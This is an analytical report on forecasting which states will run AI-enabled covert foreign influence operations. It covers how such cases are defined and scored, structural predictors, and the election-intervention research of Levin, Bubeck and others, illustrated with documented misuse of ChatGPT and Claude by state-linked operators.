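# Forecasting Which States Will Use AI for Foreign Influence, and When

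## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Governments have long tried to shape other countries' politics while hiding their own role, and some now use generative AI for part of this work. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of Russian operators who ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, while the centre's local researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

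Political scientists have been explaining foreign influence operations for decades, and most of their explanations predate generative AI. It is less clear whether those explanations can predict which state will run the next operation. A forecast needs an event defined clearly enough that two people would count it the same way, and a scoring method that doesn't reward low-effort guesses.

### What counts as a case

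An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape politics or opinion that hides who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a similar definition. The content can be true or false. Sicurella and Morača (2025), in *Analysing Enablers and Incentives of Election-Related Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, quote the European Union's test, which is "not false or misleading content, but deceptive or manipulative behaviour". A campaign that posts accurate statistics through a thousand fake personas therefore counts as an influence operation. A minister's lie at a press conference doesn't count, because he tells it under his own name.

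Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition, in which influence operations "typically" conceal their origin, so some may not. In one of Anthropic's cases, people working for Russian state media used its Claude models to write copy. Some of it went out on RT, which is well known to be Russian, and some went to a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary. Only the Telegram channel counts under the narrower definition.

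An operation is AI-enabled if generative AI did even a small part of the work, such as writing, translating, making images, planning or running accounts. In OpenAI's August 2026 case, operators in Russia were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. ChatGPT supplied social media posts and some logos. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation still counts as AI-enabled, because any higher bar would require knowing the AI's share of the labour, which outsiders almost never do. But as generative AI becomes ordinary office software, a forecast of AI-enabled operations will slowly become a forecast of influence operations in general.

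An influence effort is foreign when the sender and the target are different countries. *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro, 2019) defines a foreign effort as an attempt by country A to project content in country B, so the target is the country where the audience is. The fake research centre set out to hurt Ukraine, but its audience was in Argentina, Bolivia and other Latin American countries, so those countries are its targets and Ukraine is not.

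"State-linked" is the hardest term to define. In one of the firmer cases, Anthropic traced a radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, an offshoot of the Wagner mercenary group, and assessed that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken control of Politology in late 2023. Other cases have much weaker evidence of a state link. On the same day as the Latin American case, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian campaign built on fake journalists. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), the company thought the campaign resembled the work of a commercial actor for hire and did not attribute it to any group. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts as likely originating from China, but that does not establish who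 sponsored them.

Anthropic also found a French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites, with no evidence that any government directed it. That operation should not be attributed to France, and the same caution should apply to a company in Tehran or Moscow. Setting a lower bar for countries where the state controls business would build regime type, one of the predictors under test, into the outcome it is supposed to predict. Autocracies would then look like frequent senders partly because analysts had applied a looser standard to them.

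The cleaner rule counts an operation as state-linked when the publisher names a government, a state body or an organisation working for one as the operator or sponsor. Cases where the publisher gives only a country of origin go in a separate column. A careful forecaster then calculates the score with and without the origin-only cases, and is concerned if the two scores lead to different conclusions.

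### Which state, against whom, and when

"Which states will use AI for influence operations?" combines three questions: which state acts, against whom, and when. *When To Influence* (Kohn, 2026), an Emory University honours thesis on foreign information operations before generative AI, similarly separates whether, when and against whom. A forecaster can answer one question correctly without answering the others, for example by predicting that Russia will act but not that it will act in Bolivia, or by predicting Bolivia but getting the year wrong.

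The unit being forecast is a directed pair of states, a sender and a target, in a given year or month. A pair is a yes if the sender ran at least one disclosed, state-linked, AI-enabled influence operation against the target in that period. Russia to the Central African Republic is a yes because of the radio operation. The Central African Republic to Russia is a no, as far as anyone has published. Because only disclosed operations count, a pair whose operations all go undetected is recorded as a no. A state counts as using AI for foreign influence if any pair in which it is the sender is a yes.

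Counting directed pairs loses some information. One operation with five target countries produces five yeses, while five separate operations against one country in one year produce only one. A campaign that forces governments to issue denials counts the same as one that nobody reads. But the method avoids counting the same campaign twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding operators who appeared to use several AI models, so two developers may well report the same campaign. A count of reports would record two events, but a count of directed pairs still records one yes.

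The forecaster also has to decide what must happen in a year for it to count as a yes. The Iranian fake-journalist campaign shows how the choice matters, leaving aside whether it qualifies as state-linked. Antoniuk reports that the earliest article OpenAI identified dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, the month of the disclosure. If the event is the start of an operation, only 2025 counts as a yes. If it is the disclosure, only 2026 does, and if it is an operation being under way, both years do.

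Counting the operations under way in each calendar year yields about three times as many yes outcomes as counting only starts. Alizadeh and colleagues put the mean duration of the foreign efforts in their data at 2.2 years, and an operation of that length, starting on a random day, touches 3.2 calendar years on average (the duration plus one). Most of the extra yes outcomes are easy to predict for anyone who already knows about the operation. Starts are harder to predict, and a government preparing its defences would most like to know about them.

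The result also depends on when the forecast is scored. In August 2019 Alizadeh and colleagues counted 53 foreign efforts since 2014. A year later Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2020), in *Trends in Online Influence Efforts*, counted 76 from 2013 through 2019. Some of the increase will be new activity, but the later count also starts a year earlier, so some of it is probably old activity that came to light late. A forecast that looked like a false alarm one year can turn out the next year to have been right. The only real remedy is to set the scoring date in advance and then score again later.

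### Measuring the three predictors

Structural predictors are slow-changing features of a state or pair of states that a forecaster can use to estimate how likely an operation is. Regime type, rivalry intensity and perceived encirclement are three candidates from the study of election interference and international conflict.

Regime type, where a state falls between democracy and autocracy, is the easiest to measure because several organisations publish yearly scores. Kohn uses the electoral democracy index from V-Dem, a research project that builds its scores largely from experts' ratings, and Sicurella and Morača recommend indices such as International IDEA's Global State of Democracy. Coverage is good enough that Hunter (2026), in *Regime characteristics and online government disinformation*, could test regime type across 158 states from 2000 to 2020.

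Pairs are harder to forecast because the measure used must distinguish the sender from the target. Conflict researchers often reduce a pair to a single number. *Triangulating War* (2018), a study of the idea that democracies seldom fight each other, uses the lower of the two states' regime scores. That number is the same for Russia to Germany as for Germany to Russia, so it cannot help identify the sender. A forecast of directed pairs needs both the sender's score and the target's.

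Two kinds of data can measure rivalry intensity, meaning how hostile and how lasting a conflict is. The historical record of militarised disputes gives the number of past clashes or the years of peace since the last one. Event data track how states treat each other month by month. *Decomposing Network Influence* (2017) contains a monthly measure of cooperation between states. Dispute records barely change from one year to the next, so they can help forecast which pairs of states will be involved but are very little help in forecasting when. Event data might do better on timing.

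Neither kind of data deals well with cases where a state targets one country because of its conflict with another. Russia has little or no rivalry with Bolivia. Its conflict with Ukraine best explains the Latin American operation, and a forecaster who looks only at the Russia–Bolivia pair will miss that conflict. One fix is to add the sender's worst rivalry with any country as a separate variable, but this raises the predicted risk equally for all 189 possible targets.

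Researchers have no agreed measure of perceived encirclement, a government's belief that hostile states, alliances or movements are closing in on it. Only a few people hold that belief, and researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to use proxies.

A first possible proxy is the share of a state's neighbours that have a formal alliance with its main rival. The Correlates of War project, which collects data on interstate conflict, catalogues alliances, so the share is easy to compute and check. But it measures the location of a rival's allies, not whether a state feels encircled. It also misses foreign bases without a treaty, and protest movements that a government takes for foreign plots. And it can rise as a result of the aggression it is supposed to explain. Finland joined NATO in 2023 because Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before, so Russia's encirclement by this measure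 would jump after the invasion.

The other possible proxy is how often leaders' speeches and official statements mention encirclement, containment or foreign-backed revolution. This is closer to what leaders believe, and it changes monthly. But leaders have reasons to talk this way whether or not they believe it, for instance to justify at home something they have already decided to do. Analysts will also probably draw up the word list after reading Russian, Chinese and Iranian speeches, so it will automatically fit the known senders. Of the two proxies, the speech measure looks more promising on timing, but neither looks strong enough to support a forecast alone.

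### Rare events and misleading accuracy

About 190 states could each target 189 others, which makes 190 × 189 = 35,910 directed pairs a year. At most a few dozen of these have a disclosed operation. Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2023), in *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset*, found 78 foreign efforts from 2011 through early 2021, or roughly eight a year, in the period before most AI-enabled campaigns. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an online database of the operations in Meta's threat reports, gives a rough ceiling. It contains 214 operations, foreign and domestic together. Even if all 214 were foreign, had one target each and happened in a single year, they would cover only 0.6% of the pairs.

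The base rate is the share of possible cases in which an event happens. If 30 of the 35,910 pairs have a yes in some year, the base rate is about one in 1,200, and a forecaster who knows nothing about international politics can be right 99.92% of the time by answering "no" for every pair. Counting the starts of 30 operations by month makes this worse, because the same 30 yeses are spread over 430,920 pair-months, and always answering "no" is then right 99.99% of the time.

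Precision and recall avoid the problem by ignoring correct noes, so a forecaster earns no credit for ruling out an unlikely pair such as Bhutan targeting Paraguay. Precision is the share of the named pairs that proved right, and recall is the share of the actual yeses that the forecaster named.

Many forecasts are probabilities, which are usually scored with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)² over all pairs, where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Confident mistakes raise the score most. A forecast of 0.9 for something that does not happen has a squared error of 0.81, while a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 either way.

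Forecast scores need a baseline for comparison, and always forecasting "no" is too easy to beat. A harder one to beat is the persistence baseline, which forecasts that the states caught before will be the states caught next. For pairs, it repeats last year's list. Alizadeh and colleagues attributed 72% of the efforts in their 2019 data to Russia and most of the rest to Iran, so forecasting Russia and Iran again would have been fairly accurate about which states were responsible.

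In an invented example, a year has 30 yeses. A statistical model built on structural predictors gives 40 pairs a probability of 0.5 each and every other pair zero, and 18 of the 40 turn out to be yeses. The persistence baseline gives the previous year's 28 yeses a probability of 0.6 each, and 17 of them are yeses again.

| Forecast | Pairs named | Right | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Brier score |
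|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.916% | 0.00084 |
| Model | 40 | 18 | 45% | 60% | 99.905% | 0.00061 |
| Persistence baseline | 28 | 17 | 61% | 57% | 99.933% | 0.00055 |

The model's Brier score is 22 divided by 35,910. The 40 pairs it names add 0.25 each to the 22, and the 12 yeses it misses add 1 each. The model is less accurate than a forecaster who never names anyone, an absurd result that is reason enough to disregard accuracy. Its Brier score is clearly better than that of "always no" but worse than that of last year's list. It has one more hit than last year's list, so its recall is slightly higher, but it has 22 false alarms to the list's 11. The Brier scores are tiny because they are averaged over tens of thousands of easy noes, so only the ratios between them mean much.

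The baseline can never name a new pair. In the example, 13 of the 30 yeses are pairs that were not on last year's list, so the baseline misses all 13. If the model found three of them, those three would be the only information it added to last year's list, and a government might reasonably accept many false alarms to get them. It therefore makes sense to score new pairs separately, even though the numbers will be very small and luck will play a big part.

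Small numbers are a problem when building a model as well. Kohn had 78 cases and used Firth regression, a variant of logistic regression that corrects for the bias that arises when positive cases are scarce. AI-enabled operations have a much shorter history. Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics dates the first use of generative AI to target an election to 2019, which leaves fewer than ten yearly rounds of data. Anyone fitting a model today has to use cases from before generative AI and assume that the new tools have not changed which kinds of states run influence operations or whom they target.

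## Why states intervene in elections: explanations and the historical record

Governments interfered in foreign elections long before the internet. In January 1796 the French foreign minister told his ambassador to the United States to use every means he had to replace George Washington with a friend of France. Washington then chose to retire, so the French tried to stop John Adams from succeeding him. *'George Washington Must Go'* (Levin 2014) takes its title from that episode and examines why great powers intervene in foreign elections.

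A partisan electoral intervention is an open or covert act by a foreign power meant to help or hurt one side in another country's election. Such interventions overlap only partly with influence operations, because many interventions are open and many influence operations are unrelated to elections. But electoral interventions have by far the longer record, and political scientists have based most of their explanations on it.

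### Levin's two conditions

Levin expects a great power to intervene in an election only when two conditions hold. The power must see its interests as threatened by a candidate or party whose preferences are very different from its own and unlikely to change, and an important politician or party in the target country must agree to cooperate.

Inflexibility matters because a great power can usually wait for the result and bargain with the winner instead of intervening. In an interview for the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, Levin gave the example of the United States offering an unfriendly winner more aid in exchange for keeping a military base. Intervening is riskier because, if the other side finds out and wins anyway, a merely unfriendly government can become an enemy. So he expects powers to save intervention for opponents who would refuse such deals, either because of ideology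 or because their own voters would punish a concession.

The local partner matters because foreign governments usually know too little to help a campaign on their own. They mostly lack the electoral data, the sense of what important groups of voters want, and the messages that work in that country, all of which candidates have after years of experience. Levin therefore calls most interventions "inside jobs" and says that a power that can't get cooperation usually decides not to intervene.

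He tested this mainly by reading archives. According to the New Books Network's *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, a summary of his 2020 book, he compared three elections in which the United States intervened (Argentina in 1946, West Germany in 1953 and Guatemala in 1958) with three in which it decided not to (Venezuela in 1958, the Philippines in 1965 and Greece in 1967). Including the refusals is the best feature of the design, because a study of interventions alone could not show that the conditions are missing when a power holds back. But all six decisions were American, and six cases can make a mechanism plausible without showing how often it operates.

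The theory is also hard to use for forecasting, because whether a party's preferences are "inflexible" is a matter of judgement, and whether it has agreed to accept foreign help is usually a secret that historians may learn decades later. The cooperation condition may also matter less online. Someone who posts under invented names doesn't need a party's permission, but still has to know what will move voters.

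### The record of American and Soviet interventions

*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) introduced PEIG, a dataset of every intervention Levin could confirm by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. An act qualifies if the power intended it to help or hurt one side in an election for the national executive, and if it carried a significant cost, either immediate, such as campaign money, or later, such as lost prestige or damaged relations. In 1969, for example, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to the UTPT party in Thailand. The case counts because the records of the committee that approved the money show that the aim was to improve the party's chances. Photographs with a world leader, kind words about a candidate and ordinary election monitoring do not count.

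The cost test could be a problem for anyone extending the dataset to AI-enabled campaigns. A few hundred machine-written posts cost almost nothing to make, so they would probably qualify only because of the damage exposure could do.

Levin counted a covert case only if it was supported by an official admission, government documents, testimony from a reliable former official who took part in or witnessed it, or reporting by journalists with very good sources. Much of the Soviet evidence comes from the Mitrokhin Archive, summaries of secret files that a disgruntled KGB archivist made over 12 years and smuggled to the West. Levin included no cases after 2000, to give evidence of recent covert cases time to come out.

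Levin counted 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. There were 937 competitive national elections for the executive in those years, and he calculates that at least one of the two powers intervened in 11.3% of them, or about one in nine. That share is lower than 117 divided by 937 because both powers intervened in seven of the elections and four interventions took place in votes that were not really competitive.

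Of the 117 interventions, 75 (about 64%) were covert, meaning that the average voter did not know about them before election day. Most of the other 42 would not count as influence operations, because the intervening power acted in its own name, typically through a public threat or promise.

In 44% of the 117 interventions, the power had already intervened in an earlier election in the same country, and 71% of those repeats came in consecutive elections. So about 37 of the interventions followed an intervention by the same power at the previous election. Predicting that each power would do at the next election what it did at the last would have caught about 32% of the interventions, and roughly a third of the predicted interventions would have happened. The base rate is about 6% per power per election, so these predictions would have been right about five times as often as chance.

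The United States intervened most often in Italy (eight times), Japan (five), and Israel, Laos and Sri Lanka (four each). The Soviet Union and Russia intervened most often in West Germany (five), Finland (four) and Italy (four). Levin found no sign that either power prefers fragile democracies. In 72 cases, almost two-thirds, the target met the usual threshold for a full democracy on the Polity scale, a widely used regime index. That is about the share one would expect given where competitive elections take place. Incumbents and challengers were almost equally likely to receive help.

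Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the data to 2014 and searched the older years again for cases he had missed or could not confirm before. The new version has 37.4% more cases, about 161 in total, and Levin now estimates that one in eight elections had an intervention. The totals alone do not show that interventions became more frequent, because some of the roughly 44 added cases come from the second search of the older years. If all of them fell after 2000, the rate would be three a year, compared with two a year before. Levin also repeated one of his main tests and found no change in the effects of intervention after the Cold War.

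This is a strong record of two countries' behaviour. For forecasting AI-enabled operations, it mostly provides a base rate and evidence that past targets are likely to be targeted again.

### The gap between government and opposition

Levin's theory concentrates on the party that a foreign power fears. In *Why Do States Intervene in the Elections of Others?*, Bubeck, Jäger and colleagues (2020) argue that intervention should depend on how differently the government and the opposition treat the foreign power. If both are equally hostile, the power gains nothing by helping the opposition win. They call this difference polarization, but "policy gap" is clearer because polarization usually means something else.

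In their model, an outside power decides how much effort to put into an election. The gap, π, is the value to that power of the government's policies minus the value of the opposition's, and the weight, Γ, is how much the power cares about the country. The power can put effort c into supporting a candidate, with positive values helping the government and negative values helping the opposition. It can also put effort p into the fairness of the rules, with positive values making the election cleaner.

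The government's vote share is f = x + c + b − √b·p, where x is its true support, b is the advantage it gets from unfair rules, and c and p are the foreign power's two kinds of effort. Effort costs c² + p², so each extra unit costs more than the last. The power chooses c and p to maximize πΓf − c² − p², which gives c = πΓ/2 and p = −πΓ√b/2.

In an example with invented numbers, a power prefers the opposition (π = −1) and cares moderately about the country (Γ = 0.2), and unfair rules give the government 16 points (b = 0.16). The power sets c at −0.1, which moves ten points to the opposition, and p at 0.04, which takes another 1.6 points from the government through cleaner rules. If the power prefers the government by the same amount, the signs reverse, and it helps the government directly while tolerating dirtier rules. If the two sides are equally good for it, π is zero and it does nothing.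 Bubeck and colleagues add a term for powers that value democracy for its own sake and so have a reason to support clean elections even when they don't mind who wins.

To test the model, they needed to know where parties stood, and existing data mostly covered only governments. From elections held between 1945 and 2012, they randomly drew one Cold War election and one later election for each country. For each election, they listed about eight outside powers with a possible interest, whether or not any had intervened. These included the permanent members of the UN Security Council, regional powers, former colonial rulers, neighbours and regional organisations. Research assistants then searched press archives and histories and scored how friendly the government and the opposition were to each power, from −1 to +1, using only information about the period before the vote. The gap between the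 two scores ranges from −2 to +2.

In Peru in 1945, both sides were friendly to the United States, so the gap between them was zero. In Moldova's 1996 presidential election, the government was unfriendly to Russia and the opposition was friendly, so the gap was −2, the widest possible in the opposition's favour.

This design is close to a forecast of directed pairs. Each case combines one possible sender with one election, and the data include the cases without an intervention.

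For American interventions, the researchers compared their gap with two other measures, how a country's government votes at the United Nations and the left–right distance between parties' manifestos. They scored support for a candidate, and support for a cleaner or dirtier process, from −1 to +1. The slopes show how much each score changes when a measure rises by one point, and asterisks mark slopes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

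| Measure | Elections | Candidate support: slope | Variation explained | Process support: slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government–opposition gap | 232 | 0.190* | 30% | −0.134* | 8% |
| Government's UN voting | 221 | 0.070 | 1% | −0.336* | 11% |
| Left–right gap in manifestos | 58 | 0.176* | 9% | −0.012 | 0% |

The gap is clearly the best predictor of whom the United States backs. Bubeck and colleagues say that it beats the alternatives in general, but this is a slight overstatement, since UN voting explains slightly more of the variation in support for clean or dirty rules. UN voting does not account for the opposition at all, however.

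They also ran a logistic regression, in which a one-point rise in the gap multiplies the odds of American support for the government by about eleven. For a poor, undemocratic country during the Cold War, their coefficients imply a probability of that support of roughly 1% when the gap is zero, 14% when it is one and 63% when it is two. Few structural predictors in political science separate cases this sharply.

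The pattern also holds for other powers. Across 1,668 pairs of a possible intervener and an election, the slope for candidate support is 0.169, and the gap explains 24% of the variation. The slope was steeper during the Cold War (0.201) than afterwards (0.140). The model also implies that a gap should matter more where the stakes are higher, but the evidence for this was only suggestive, not statistically significant.

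These results are harder to apply to covert online campaigns because the most common kind of candidate intervention in the data, at 32%, is a public endorsement. Campaign money and propaganda make up 25%, and economic rewards tied to a candidate 16%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some covert cases, and Moldova in 1996 looks like one. They recorded no Russian intervention there despite the maximum gap, but Lucan Way and Adam Casey list it as a case of direct Russian support for Petru Lucinschi. If such omissions are typical, the true effect of the gap is probably larger than the estimate, as Bubeck and colleagues suggest.

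The model has two other weaknesses for prediction. A party may lean towards a foreign power because it already expects that power's help, in which case the gap is partly a result of intervention. Also, nobody fitted the model to older elections and then tested it on newer ones, so its forecasting accuracy is unknown.

Even so, the gap changes from election to election, unlike regime type and rivalry. Most election dates are known in advance, so the gap can help forecast when a state will intervene as well as whom it will target. Measuring it is laborious, because someone has to read the sources for every election and every possible sender. Bubeck and colleagues trained a text classifier that matched their coders' positive or negative judgements up to 80% of the time, though, and today's language models could presumably do better.

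### When rivals back opposite sides

Bubeck and Marinov (2019), in *How Election Interventions Work*, found that in three-quarters of elections the candidates disagree in a way that matters to at least one foreign power. In about half of those, another power or group of powers has the opposite preference, so foreign powers want different winners in roughly three elections out of eight.

Bubeck and Marinov also found that more than half of all elections draw some outside intervention, far more than Levin's one in nine. The two figures don't really conflict, because Bubeck and Marinov count interventions by many more powers than Levin's two and include endorsements and efforts to change the rules, most of which Levin leaves out.

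In the model, such contests look wasteful. If one power gains from a government victory exactly what another gains from its defeat, they put equal effort into opposite sides and leave the vote share unchanged. Each would be better off if both stayed out, but neither can safely stay out alone. If one cares more than the other, the result moves only by the difference in their efforts.

Despite their Cold War rivalry, Levin found that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia backed opposing sides in only seven elections, about 6% of those with an intervention. Former officials often justified their interventions by claiming that the other side was doing the same, but Levin concludes that the other superpower's intervention was usually a minor factor in the decision to intervene.

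That seems right as an account of motives but too strong for forecasting. The United States intervened in roughly 9% of elections and the Soviet Union or Russia in roughly 4%, so if they had chosen elections independently, both would have intervened in about three. They overlapped in seven, more than double that number. Italy, the only country among both powers' five most frequent targets, contributes to the pattern. But whenever Levin confirmed an intervention by one power, he made a special effort to look for one by the other, which would turn up more overlaps than an even search. One power's involvement is probably a modest warning sign of the other's.

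### Encirclement and regime survival

The explanations so far trace intervention to the target, either to a threatening candidate or to a gap between its parties. Other scholars trace it to the sender's fears, such as the fear of encirclement. In a more specific version, the regime-survival argument, rulers who fear that protesters will overthrow them blame foreign democracies for the protests and try to weaken or discredit those democracies in return.

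The broadest form of the premise, stated in *From Free Speech to False Speech* (Brooks-Bitterli, 2026), is that the existence of democracies threatens the legitimacy of authoritarian regimes. If so, an autocracy has a reason to attack a distant democracy even when both main candidates would treat the autocracy the same way. The policy-gap model predicts no intervention in that case, so the two explanations can in principle be distinguished.

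Russia is the usual example of a state that intervenes in foreign elections. *Russian Foreign Election Interventions Since 1991* (Way and Casey, 2018) lists 27 Russian interventions and divides them into two waves. The 11 cases from 1991 to 2014 were all in former Soviet countries, and Moscow mostly used conventional means. In 1994 it supplied cheap energy to support Viacheslav Kebich's campaign in Belarus, and Russian television gave Leonid Kuchma the exposure in Ukraine that he could not get on local stations, which his opponent controlled. The 16 cases since 2015 were mostly in Western democracies and relied on disinformation, hacking and support for far-right parties.

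Way and Casey think Moscow had different aims in each wave. In the earlier wave it wanted pro-Russian winners and cared little whether they were autocrats, as the policy-gap explanation would predict. In Ukraine in 1994 and Moldova in 2005, it worked against incumbents whom they describe as anti-Russian autocrats, and it accidentally made politics there more competitive. They describe the later wave as clearly aimed at undermining democratic government in the West, which fits the regime-survival explanation better. But they infer that aim from the choice of targets and methods, and several of the later cases also fit the policy-gap explanation. For example, the National Front in France and the Leave side in the Brexit referendum both offered Moscow something their opponents did not.

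They found little sign that the efforts changed results. Only four of the 11 early cases turned out as Russia wanted. For the later cases, their table lists ten of 16 outcomes as at least partly favourable, while their shorter article for Good Authority, a politics site, gives nine and leaves out the Catalan independence referendum. They saw both a favourable outcome and some evidence that Russia had contributed to it in only five of the 27 cases.

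The list contains only elections and other events in which Russia interfered, so it can't show how often Russia chose not to. It also mixes types of event, since four of the later cases are referendums and two are hacks of political parties outside any election. Part of the jump after 2015 may also be due to journalists and intelligence agencies looking harder for interference after the 2016 American election.

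In *Russian Influence in 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Nelson (2022) compared protecting the regime and restoring Russia's international status as motives for the Kremlin. He concluded that both were present and that protecting the regime came first. His evidence is the sequence of events and what Russian officials said about them. Popular uprisings known as the colour revolutions removed governments in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, and large protests reached Russia in 2011 and 2012. Russian officials blamed the United States. Russia's 2014 military doctrine listed foreign use of information technology against a state's political independence among the external dangers to the country.

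The timing only partly supports Nelson's explanation. Way and Casey list one intervention between 1997 and 2003 and three between 2004 and 2006, all three after the uprising in Georgia, which fits his explanation. But they list none from 2011 to 2013, when by his account Putin felt most vulnerable. The wave of interventions in the West started in 2015, after the annexation of Crimea and the sanctions that followed. Conflict with the West over Ukraine would explain that date at least as well as fear of protesters in Moscow.

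The 2016 American election doesn't settle the matter either. Nelson reports that American intelligence agencies thought Putin saw the promotion of democracy as a threat to his regime. They also thought the Kremlin preferred Donald Trump for his positions on Syria and Ukraine, which is a clear policy gap. Both explanations predict an intervention against Hillary Clinton. The journalist Anna Arutunyan, whom Nelson discusses, doubts that there was much of a plan. She describes Russian interference as a series of opportunistic responses by loosely supervised hackers, lobbyists and businesspeople, driven by a general belief that the West is attacking Russia. If she is right, that belief could be real and still do little to help predict when a particular operation will happen.

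Way and Casey, Levin, and Bubeck and colleagues have no variable for perceived encirclement. Nelson doesn't measure it either, relying instead on doctrine, speeches and the judgement of other scholars. He also studies only one country, so his work can't show whether governments that feel encircled intervene more than governments that don't. A real test would score many states' sense of encirclement each year, before anyone looked at their operations, and include governments that felt encircled but left other countries' elections alone. Until somebody does this, encirclement is a plausible explanation for Russia's interventions, but its value as a predictor is unknown.

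### Why the record cannot rank regimes

The United States, a democracy, carried out 69% of the interventions in Levin's data up to 2000, although the regime-survival argument suggests that autocracies are more likely to intervene. It has continued to intervene since. Before Argentina's legislative elections in October 2025, President Trump threatened to withhold a $20 billion support package if Javier Milei's party lost. Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the method was not unusual, though the size of the package was. More than 30% of the interventions since the end of the Cold War have involved explicit threats or promises.

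Levin's data can't support the conclusion that democracies interfere more than autocracies. It covers only two powers, which he chose because he could get evidence on them. Congressional investigations and declassified files exposed many American operations, and Mitrokhin's smuggled summaries exposed many Soviet ones. Levin found no comparable evidence on China, France or Britain. He mentions that Iran probably intervened in Iraq's 2010 election, and that Hugo Chávez's Venezuela did so in Peru in 2006 and in Nicaragua in 2006 and 2011. His count includes none of these cases, nor would it include any interventions by China.

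Even perfect records for two countries could not isolate the effect of regime type. The United States was a democracy for the whole period, but it was also richer, had more allies and had more bases to protect. Any of those differences could explain why it intervened 81 times and the other country 36 times. Covering more elections would not separate these explanations, because the comparison would still include only two countries.

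Russia's history offers slight evidence on whether regime type affects intervention. Russia went from a Soviet dictatorship to competitive elections in the 1990s, then became more authoritarian. It did not stop intervening when it became freer. Levin finds that the United States and Russia both kept intervening often after the Cold War, and three of Way and Casey's cases date from 1994 and 1996, when Russia was at its most open. But this is one country over a few years, during which its power and borders also changed.

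Bubeck and colleagues' data include far more senders. They report that the United States is more committed to cleaner elections than any other intervener in the data, but their results for all powers are pooled and do not test whether democracies or autocracies intervene more. Their list of possible interveners is also weighted towards strong states and neighbours, so it provides little evidence about small, distant senders. They raise the possibility that the United States intervenes most because it is powerful and knows how elections work.

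The method of intervention may matter too. A superpower that can offer $20 billion in public has less need of fake accounts than a poorer state under sanctions. Russia is well ahead in records of online campaigns, which can include any sender. So an explanation of which states intervene openly in elections might not explain which ones run covert campaigns, with or without AI.

The election studies are therefore much better for predicting a known intervener's targets than for predicting which states will intervene. Forecasters can rely with some confidence on their findings about the persistence of targets and the policy gap, but should draw almost nothing from them about which regimes to watch.

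### The cost-benefit inequality and cheaper content

All these explanations describe parts of one decision. Bubeck and colleagues write that the appeal of an intervention depends on the importance of the policy at stake, on how much the winner's identity matters, and on the likelihood of success. Levin's work adds the danger of exposure. Kohn, who sorts predictors of online operations into motive, vulnerability and capability, divides up much the same ground. Written as an inequality, a government that weighs these things should intervene when

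d × S > C + e × H

Here d is how much the operation would raise the chance of the preferred result, and S is the value of that result to the government. C is the cost of the operation, e is the chance that someone exposes it, and H is the harm that exposure would do. The policy gap is part of S. A cooperative local partner and a close race both raise d.

Generative AI most obviously lowers C, the cost of an operation, because it writes and translates posts and makes images at a small fraction of what staff would cost. The numbers in the table below are invented and in arbitrary units, and the only change is that C falls from 6 to 1.

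| Invented pair | d | S | Expected gain (d × S) | Expected harm (e × H) | Total cost before AI | Total cost with AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power and a hostile rival | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 30% × 20 = 6 | 12 | 7 | Acts either way |
| Middle power and a neighbour | 1% | 600 | 6 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 8 | 3 | Acts only with AI |
| Middle power and a vital ally | 1% | 600 | 6 | 10% × 300 = 30 | 36 | 31 | Never acts |
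| Small state and a country it barely knows | 0.1% | 600 | 0.6 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 8 | 3 | Never acts |
| Any state and a country whose parties agree | 1% | 0 | 0 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 8 | 3 | Never acts |

Only one pair crosses the threshold. The great power was already intervening, so it may now run more or larger operations, but a count of directed pairs would not change. The middle power would like to influence its ally's election, but the harm from getting caught would far outweigh the savings on content. The small state doesn't know what would persuade voters in a country it barely understands. Where both parties offer the same policy, intervening is pointless even if content is free.

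Small states face the difficulty that Levin stresses. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that AI may make fake news easier to create, but that the bottleneck is knowing which fake news changes votes, and that new technology won't solve this. The first point is surely right, but the claim about new technology is less certain, because language models can also summarise a country's press and draft messages for particular groups of voters. That might raise d a little for an operator with no local partner, though the election record doesn't show how much.

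AI could also raise or lower the chance of exposure. An operation with fewer employees has fewer people who can leak, and fluent text removes the language mistakes that give foreign accounts away. But the company that runs a commercial model can see an operator's requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed operations this way. If the chance of exposure for the middle power in the table rose from 10% to above 25%, that state would again choose not to intervene, even with content at the lower price.

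Exposure may do little harm to some governments. Nelson found that sanctions did too little damage to Russia to deter it. He also discusses the argument that Moscow gained from the widespread belief that it had swung an American election. If so, exposure partly benefited it. Such states were already willing to interfere before generative AI existed, so cheaper content should affect how much they interfere more than whether they do.

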